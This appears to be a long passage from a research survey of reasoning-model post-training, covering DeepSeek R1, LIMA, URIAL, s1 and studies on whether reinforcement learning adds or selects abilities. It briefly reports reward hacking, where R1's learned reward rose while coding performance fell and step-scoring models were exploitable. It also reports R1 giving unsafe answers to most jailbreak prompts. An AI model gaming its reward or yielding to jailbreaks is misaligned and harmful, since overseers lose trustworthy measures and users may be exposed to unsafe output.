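The large gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard in the last stage call for caution, because the judging prompt for DeepSeek's reward model begins with the same instructions that Arena-Hard gives its judge. DeepSeek was therefore training R1 on something close to the test's own criterion. But people also liked R1's answers. On January 24, 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, after the ranking was adjusted for style.

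When DeepSeek trained R1 against a learned helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, a problem it had avoided with R1-Zero by not using learned reward models. DeepSeek therefore limited this kind of training to a few hundred steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that preference rewards were feasible only at the end, after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

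### What the training cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, a little over eight days. The supplement to the paper gives the full cost, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

| Part of the work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

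Each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers thus cost about four cents. V3's pretraining would cost $5.6 million at the same hourly price, using Lambert's figure for its GPU-hours, so the reasoning models added about 5% to that cost. InstructGPT's share of 1.8% isn't directly comparable, because it is measured in operations and DeepSeek's is measured in hours. Chips usually perform fewer operations per hour when generating text than in pretraining, so R1's share of operations was probably lower than 5%.

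The $294,000 covers only the successful runs, and leaves out salaries and the pay of the people who checked and rewrote the data. It also excludes DeepSeek's first trials of the method, on a 30-billion-parameter model with a different type of chip, and the compute used on small models that failed and on two approaches it gave up. One of these approaches scored each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the scoring model was open to reward hacking. The other was tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many possible continuations. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a model to judge unfinished solutions well enough to guide the search.

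### Where R1 fell short

R1 improved on V3 much less in software engineering than in contest programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, R1 scored 65.9% and V3 scored 36.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in existing software, R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no long reasoning stage, scored 50.8%. For R1's training method to work at scale, automatic checks have to be fast as well as reliable. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the tests take a long time to run, which slows training.

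For writing and other tasks without a clear right answer, DeepSeek had no reliable reward and still depended on human annotation. R1 also couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. Worked examples in the prompt, which had helped GPT-3 so much, consistently made R1 perform worse.

Reasoning training did not make the model safer. When DeepSeek tested its models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for V3. A separate filter in DeepSeek's service reduced R1's rate to 4.3%, but that filter doesn't come with the downloaded model.

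The claim that R1-Zero learned to reason without human examples also needs qualifying. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, but it found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore probably seen a lot of step-by-step reasoning, including some from stronger models. It can't have copied o1, because its data ends in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. As a further check, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, with reinforcement learning alone. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. This shows that the method works without exposure to o1's output, but answers from older models such as GPT-4 could have helped in both cases.

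### Four months from o1-preview to R1

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's December version of o1 in mathematics and contest programming, scoring 79.8% against 79.2% on AIME and earning a Codeforces rating of 2,029 against 2,061. It scored lower on GPQA, with 71.5% against 75.7%, and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, with 30.1% against 47.0%. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, so DeepSeek had evidently caught up more in reasoning training than in other areas.

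An open model had caught up with o1-preview even sooner, but only in mathematics. QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba released before the end of 2024, scored 50.0% on AIME with one answer per question, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. On GPQA, it scored 54.5%, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview.

DeepSeek had been working on the problem for longer than the four months between the releases of o1-preview and R1. It published GRPO seven months before o1-preview came out, and its experiments with Qwen2-Math-7B appear to have started before o1-preview's release too.

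Once the method was public, others could repeat parts of it with very little compute. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues in Singapore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100 chips, and it scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, about the same as o1-preview. The model already specialized in mathematics before this training, and the result covers only that subject.

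## What a thousand examples can do: LIMA and s1

LIMA and s1 each used supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, an even simpler method than Liu and colleagues' day of reinforcement learning. LIMA turned a base model into a chat assistant in May 2023, and s1 turned an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model in January 2025.

| | LIMA | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA 65B, a base model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model |
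| Training examples | 1,000 requests, with answers mostly from people | 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model |
| Amount of text | about 750,000 tokens | about 4.7 million tokens |
| Main test | people's preferences on 300 requests | exams in mathematics and science |

Both teams concluded that their models already had the abilities in question and that the examples only brought them out.

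### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, which here means instruction tuning and RLHF, then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already write many kinds of text, including good answers to questions, and post-training gets it to write those answers. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

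The team, mostly at Meta, tested that prediction on Meta's LLaMA 65B. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied requests but answers in a uniform style. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they kept only well-rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any written in the first person.

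LIMA's fine-tuning made 15 passes over the data. By the usual estimate, this took about 0.05 petaflop/s-days of compute, a hundredth of what InstructGPT's supervised stage used.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 requests. They preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time and rated LIMA's as equal or better the other 43%. LIMA's answer was rated equal or better 46% of the time against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. Workers also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. This comparison best isolates the effect of the fine-tuning data, because the two models had identical pretraining.

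Experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggested why so few examples could work. ChatGPT graded the model's responses no higher when it was trained on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers. Filtering the answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. In another test, adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data, which had contained none, raised the share of excellent replies in live conversations from 45% to 76% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so this is good evidence that LLaMA could largely do so already.

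LIMA's preference study compared the model with five others, but not with the untuned LLaMA given a carefully written prompt. The study therefore couldn't show how much the thousand examples added to what a skilled user could already get from LLaMA.

### A prompt in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, ran that missing comparison on other models. Their method, URIAL, requires no training. It puts about 1,000 tokens before each request, made up of a general description of a helpful and harmless assistant followed by three sample requests with answers. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style by first engaging with the question, then listing points in order and closing with a short summary.

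The team scored responses to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, mostly using GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the average scores.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Developer's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

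On the two stronger base models, prompting with three examples worked better than the developers' post-training. Style accounted for much of the effect. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B ordinary examples with plain answers and no description of the assistant, it scored only 3.18. OpenAI's labelers had preferred InstructGPT to prompted GPT-3 by a clear margin, so either the prompts or the base models had improved a great deal since then, or style affects GPT-4's scores more than it affected the labelers' preferences.

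Lin and colleagues also had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write answers, then checked how the base model would have ranked each token. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens reflected style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of an answer.

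These percentages overstate the base model's ability, because at every position it continues text the chat model has already written. On its own, it might begin differently and never reach the answer. A few changed tokens can also matter a lot, since one wrong number ruins a calculation. Although URIAL matched the chat models on most kinds of request, it was weak at coding and mathematics. Lin and colleagues don't recommend it as a replacement for fine-tuning in every case.

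### Copying ChatGPT's style

The evidence from LIMA and URIAL depends on judges who might reward good style more than a correct answer. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can happen. The team at the University of California, Berkeley fine-tuned 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and on similar collections. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

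On standard benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the imitation models did no better than the base models they started from, and more ChatGPT data didn't help. The scores below are for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After broad imitation of ChatGPT | After imitation on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
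| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models had learned its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered again. GPT-4 judged 98% of that model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 57% of the base model's. In one example, the imitation model explained a reinforcement learning method in ChatGPT's format, but the explanation was completely wrong.

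This undermines LIMA's preference results more than it does the hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues agree that models get most of their abilities from pretraining, and they found that a larger base model improved results far more than additional imitation data. Their last column is harder to interpret because training on 6,000 questions like those in the test raised both models' scores, but the models may have learned facts or only how to give the short answers the test expects.

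### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A later paper, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), isolated the part of post-training that only changes the choice of tokens at the end of the model's computation, then added it to the base model. The base model began to organize its answers in steps, and that alone made some of them correct. This superficial part reproduced the gains in safety and politeness, but only part of the gains on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA, where post-training had evidently changed more than wording.

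Critics of the hypothesis also cite the amount of data that post-training can require. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Lambert and others argue that if a model already had an ability, a little training should bring it to its best score. On many tasks, however, the score levels off only after a lot of post-training. The results on OpenMathInstruct 2 fit this pattern, although most of the gain came early.

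The 2026 paper argues that the hypothesis was too vague to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". It proposes measuring task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. If a program can use a pretrained model and needs only a short addition to do well, pretraining supplied most of what the task requires. In experiments with two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, programs using the post-trained models matched the strong performance of those using the pretrained models but were far shorter. This supports a modest form of the hypothesis, in which post-training mainly makes abilities easier to reach. It also suggests that the argument lasted so long because the original wording left unclear whether a model has an ability that takes a long program to draw out.

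### s1: a thousand worked solutions

Mathematics was where the hypothesis looked weakest, and s1 applied the same idea there. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, most of them mathematics competitions. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, write a chain of thought and an answer for each. Then they reduced the set to 1,000 in three steps:

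1. **Quality.** They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581.
2. **Difficulty.** They removed every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496.
3. **Diversity.** They picked a subject at random, then a question within it, favoring questions on which Gemini had reasoned at length. They repeated this until they had 1,000. (Of these, 384 came directly from datasets they considered especially good.)

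The team did not require Gemini's answers to be correct, and a grading model judged only 53.6% of those in the final set correct. They wanted to teach the process of reasoning, so a long attempt that ended in a wrong answer was still useful.

Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, this would cost $14. That excludes the cost of the team's trial runs and of using Gemini to generate about 210 million tokens of reasoning for the full pool.

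The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with MATH500 being a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher) | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

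s1 did better than o1-preview in mathematics but much worse in science. It also beat a majority vote among 64 answers from its starting model, so the gain came from more than extra test-time compute.

The choice of examples seems to have mattered. Training on a thousand questions drawn at random from the pool gave a score of 36.7% on AIME, and training on a thousand chosen only for diversity gave 26.7%, no better than the starting model. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%. The two 2024 AIME exams had only 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between training on all 59,000 examples and on s1's 1,000 runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the test is too small to show that the other 58,000 examples were useless.

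Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining data contained a great deal of reasoning and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. A later text on the same model, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), makes the stronger claim that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights". The experiment can't support a claim that strong, because its starting model had already been through Alibaba's post-training, which may have supplied some of the ability. LIMA began with a base model, so it is the better test of what pretraining alone provides.

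### Budget forcing

s1's developers also wanted to control how long the model thinks. A reasoning model ends its chain of thought with a special marker and then gives its answer. Budget forcing, their method, takes control of that marker. To cut the thinking short, the program inserts the marker itself, and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. To prolong it, the program blocks the marker when the model tries to stop and adds the word "Wait".

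In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to finish. After "Wait" was added, it rechecked the word and found the third.

When simply told how many tokens to use, the model kept to the limit in only 40% of the tests, because it can't reliably count its own tokens. When the limit was on the number of steps, the model wrote fewer but longer steps.

Adding "Wait" twice to make the model continue reasoning raised s1's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 53.3%, and adding it four times raised the score to 56.7%, a total gain of two problems out of 30. On AIME 2025 the score rose from 26.7% to 36.7%, or three problems. Six additions gave no further gain, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into a loop. On MATH500, four additions slightly lowered the score. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that technical details, such as how many questions the computer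 processes at once, can also change scores noticeably, so gains of two or three problems are weak evidence.

The team's second version of the model, s1.1, gives more reason for doubt. Released seven days after s1, it was trained on the same 1,000 questions but with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Adding "Wait" to s1.1's reasoning did not change either AIME score, though it raised GPQA by up to three points. Perhaps the longer checks in R1's reasoning had already given s1.1 most of the benefit that adding "Wait" gave s1. Budget forcing remains a precise way to shorten reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, describes s1.1 models in several sizes that combine budget forcing with majority voting and other methods that sample many answers.

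### The distilled versions of R1

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and DeepSeek did it on a much larger scale. It fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the models ranged from a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters to Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on them in this process.

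DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model Qwen2.5-32B, with nearly the same settings as for R1-Zero. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the distilled versions did better than the small model trained this way, and that the two largest distilled versions outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in coding and mathematics.

This is probably because a small model rarely produces good solutions for reinforcement learning to strengthen, while a distilled model is trained on complete ones from the start. The comparison leaves out the work of training R1, the teacher, but that only has to be done once, and any number of smaller models can then learn from it.

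With s1.1 and the distilled Qwen, it is possible to compare 1,000 examples from R1 with 800,000:

| Model | Examples and teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 from Gemini | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 from R1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 from R1 | 58.3 or 72.6 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | (the teacher) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

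Muennighoff and colleagues list the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's distilled model as 72.6% in their main comparison and 58.3% in a later one. That model was trained on 799,000 more examples than s1.1. It scored 16 points above s1.1 by the higher figure, but had almost no advantage by the lower figure or on the other three tests. Neither model came close to R1 on AIME 2025. Because the reported scores conflict, and because s1.1 began with an instruction-tuned model and DeepSeek with a base model, it remains unclear how much adding data helps a model of this size when the teacher stays the same.

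### Cheap to copy, with the right base and teacher

LIMA appeared six months after ChatGPT, and s1 less than five months after o1-preview. In each case a small team reproduced much of the earlier model's visible behavior with a tiny fraction of the effort. R1-Zero's training took about 14,000 times as many GPU-hours as s1's. Most of the effort in a new training method evidently goes into finding out that it works and producing the first model with the new behavior, which other developers can then copy from examples.

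Imitating example answers works well only when the base model is already strong. URIAL outperformed the developers' own fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, but not of the weaker Llama 2 7B. Gudibande and colleagues trained small LLaMA models to imitate ChatGPT's style, but the models did not gain its knowledge. By 2025 anyone could download a strong model like Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had already pretrained. s1 started from that model, so its $14 cost covers only the fine-tuning.

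A model learning to reason by imitation also needs good solutions to imitate. Replacing Gemini's solutions with R1's for the same 1,000 questions raised the AIME 2025 score from 8 problems to 15, a larger gain than any amount of budget forcing produced. Solutions from Claude 3.7 worked less well than R1's. LIMA could rely on answers that people had already posted online, but people seldom write down thousands of words of trial and error when solving a problem. Nobody outside OpenAI could train on o1's hidden chains of thought, but Google and DeepSeek let users see their models' reasoning, and s1 used both within weeks.

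## Does reasoning training add abilities or select them?

Reasoning training raised DeepSeek's base model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may already have been able to solve them occasionally and training made it do so more often. Testing with one attempt per problem isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts scores about the same as one that never succeeds. Researchers therefore give the base model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem and check whether any are correct.

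### Success in k attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance for one problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

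The fraction is the share of all groups of k answers that contain no correct one, and 𝔼 is the average over problems. Suppose 2 of 10 sampled answers are right and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three answers, and 56 of them include neither correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting p = 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 49%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. The estimator comes from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code.

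Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, a test has two problems:

| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With 64 attempts, the base model solves the first problem 99.9% of the time and the second 96% of the time. Training made the model six times as accurate on a single attempt, but the trained model never solves the second problem. The trained model is therefore better for a user who wants one answer, while the base model is better for a user who can check 64.

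### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. They used six problem sets, sampling up to 128 answers per problem on some and up to 1,024 on others. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Tests on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results.

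The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it along the way. The table shows percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

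After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points. Much of the later training evidently made the model better at problems it had already trained on.

The loss of coverage was small, and it didn't happen with every algorithm. When the team compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on new problems, the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7% at k = 256, against 69.1% for the base model. These results are better evidence that training adds little coverage than that it reduces it.

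On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that reasoning training makes a model more likely to use solutions it can already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Distillation had a different effect in their tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs beat its base model at every number of attempts tested, which suggests that it learned kinds of reasoning the base model lacked.

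### Lucky guesses and short training runs

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after the team removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

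These checks address most of the objection, though six AIME problems are a very small sample. The measured gain also depends on how answers are scored. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which training often showed larger gains when an answer counted only if its chain of thought was also valid.

Critics also argued that the training runs were too short to produce anything new. Nvidia's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for much longer. It used GRPO with several additions to keep the model exploring, including regular resets of the reference model used to limit drift. Nvidia reported that the trained model found solutions the starting model didn't reach even with extensive sampling.

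In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the ProRL models with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

The results varied by task. On difficult graph-coloring puzzles, the first ProRL model solved 96% with one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On leg-counting puzzles, it solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

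Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. If two identical models each solve a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, there is a 23% chance that only the first will solve it within 4,096 attempts, and the same chance that only the second will. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a split of 175 to 48.

Longer training therefore did not reverse Yue and colleagues' result overall, but it weakened the idea of a strict upper limit. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even when training adds new ones.

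Researchers disagree about when training adds abilities. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite on AIME 2025 and Minerva, where coverage grew partway through training but ended below its starting level. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the selection view with evidence that current methods mostly strengthen reasoning patterns already dominant early in training.

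### Random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards unrelated to whether their answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so it can't have taught Qwen which answers are right. One explanation involves GRPO's clip, which limits how much a token's probability can increase. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never does, because its limit would be 1.08 and probabilities can't exceed 1. Random updates may therefore favor whatever the model already does most often.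 Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style that resembles computer code, and if this is also its most accurate style, using it more often will raise the model's score.

That account is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found the clipping effect too small to act as a training signal and also saw gains in models outside the Qwen family. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changed entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over possible tokens.

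Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoided this by using newly generated arithmetic problems. On these, rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen until it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

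The training questions matter too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reproduced Qwen's gain with random rewards on 100 mathematics questions. With 10,000 varied chat requests instead, Qwen barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. OLMo 3 got worse with both datasets. Its general performance collapsed after about 400 steps on the chat requests, while the mathematics questions cut its GSM8K score from 86% to about 32% but left its other abilities largely intact.

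Clay and colleagues think narrow training concentrates a model on its usual answers, which helps if those answers are good. This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo 3. OLMo 3's usual answers on GSM8K were mostly right before training, so by this account it should have improved too.

A gain by Qwen2.5-Math on MATH500 is poor evidence of new ability, since random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. This doesn't show that correct rewards are useless. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to estimate how much a model can improve without feedback about correctness.

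### Unequal comparisons

Several testing flaws can exaggerate the gains from reasoning training, including leaked test questions and giving the trained model more attempts than the base model. In the invented example above, comparing the base model's pass@1 with the trained model's pass@64 would show a rise from 7.5% to 50%, even though the base model scores 98% with 64 attempts.

Tu and colleagues reran published models under the same settings and averaged the results of 32 single attempts at each problem. The table compares the models' scores on AIME 2024.

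| Model | Reported | Run again |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| ProRL, first version | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% |

Random variation and sampling settings can move an AIME score by three to five points, so only the first three gaps clearly exceed the noise. The original reports also used different scoring methods, so a gap doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

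A model can also raise its score by refusing fewer questions. On a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a model of the same size with reasoning training left 63. On the questions both attempted, they were almost equally accurate, at 17.4% and 17.1%. DeepSeek-R1 also left fewer questions unanswered than V3 (81 compared with 480), but it was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%).

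The base model can also be a misleading baseline if its earlier training already included instruction or reasoning data, as with OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3-Base. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose pretraining included long chains of thought in every phase.

### Training chess models from the beginning

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by building small models whose pretraining data they know completely. Shen, Li and colleagues did this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, written as sequences of moves. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every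 move of the solution.

The team could measure the probability the model assigned to every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it also raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but in other hard positions it made the model more confident in a wrong move. These gains and losses can cancel out, which would explain why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models.

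A single move with a probability of 4% is within the base model's reach, since 64 samples would include it at least once 93% of the time. A puzzle that needs three such moves in a row is much harder. If the chances are independent, the base model produces the whole solution about once in 15,600 attempts. Raising the probability of each move can therefore turn a very rare solution into a common one, even though the base model could already make each move.

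The study also measured how pretraining affects the return on reinforcement learning. Within the range it tested, the results fit

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. L is the pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts human moves better. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. The function f gives R when C equals C_ref, and g gives the increase in R from each tenfold increase in C. If g were 0.06, using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning would raise R by six percentage points.

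Models with lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and final score was −0.93 at the lowest reference amount of compute and −0.99 at the highest, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with a higher score. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found both patterns again in mathematics, using versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

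At small compute budgets, the best results came from putting nearly all the compute into pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share for reinforcement learning that gave the best pass@1 rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of the same compute. The exact percentages may not apply to large language models, but the trend shows why a lab might use little compute for reinforcement learning at first and much more once its base model is strong.

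### Building new procedures from known steps

Two other controlled studies give better evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on an artificial language with simple replacement rules, where one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

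At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The researchers could check every replacement against the rules, and they found that the model had built valid shortcuts and kept reusing them. Each level had only 16 problems, but the researchers saw a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits.

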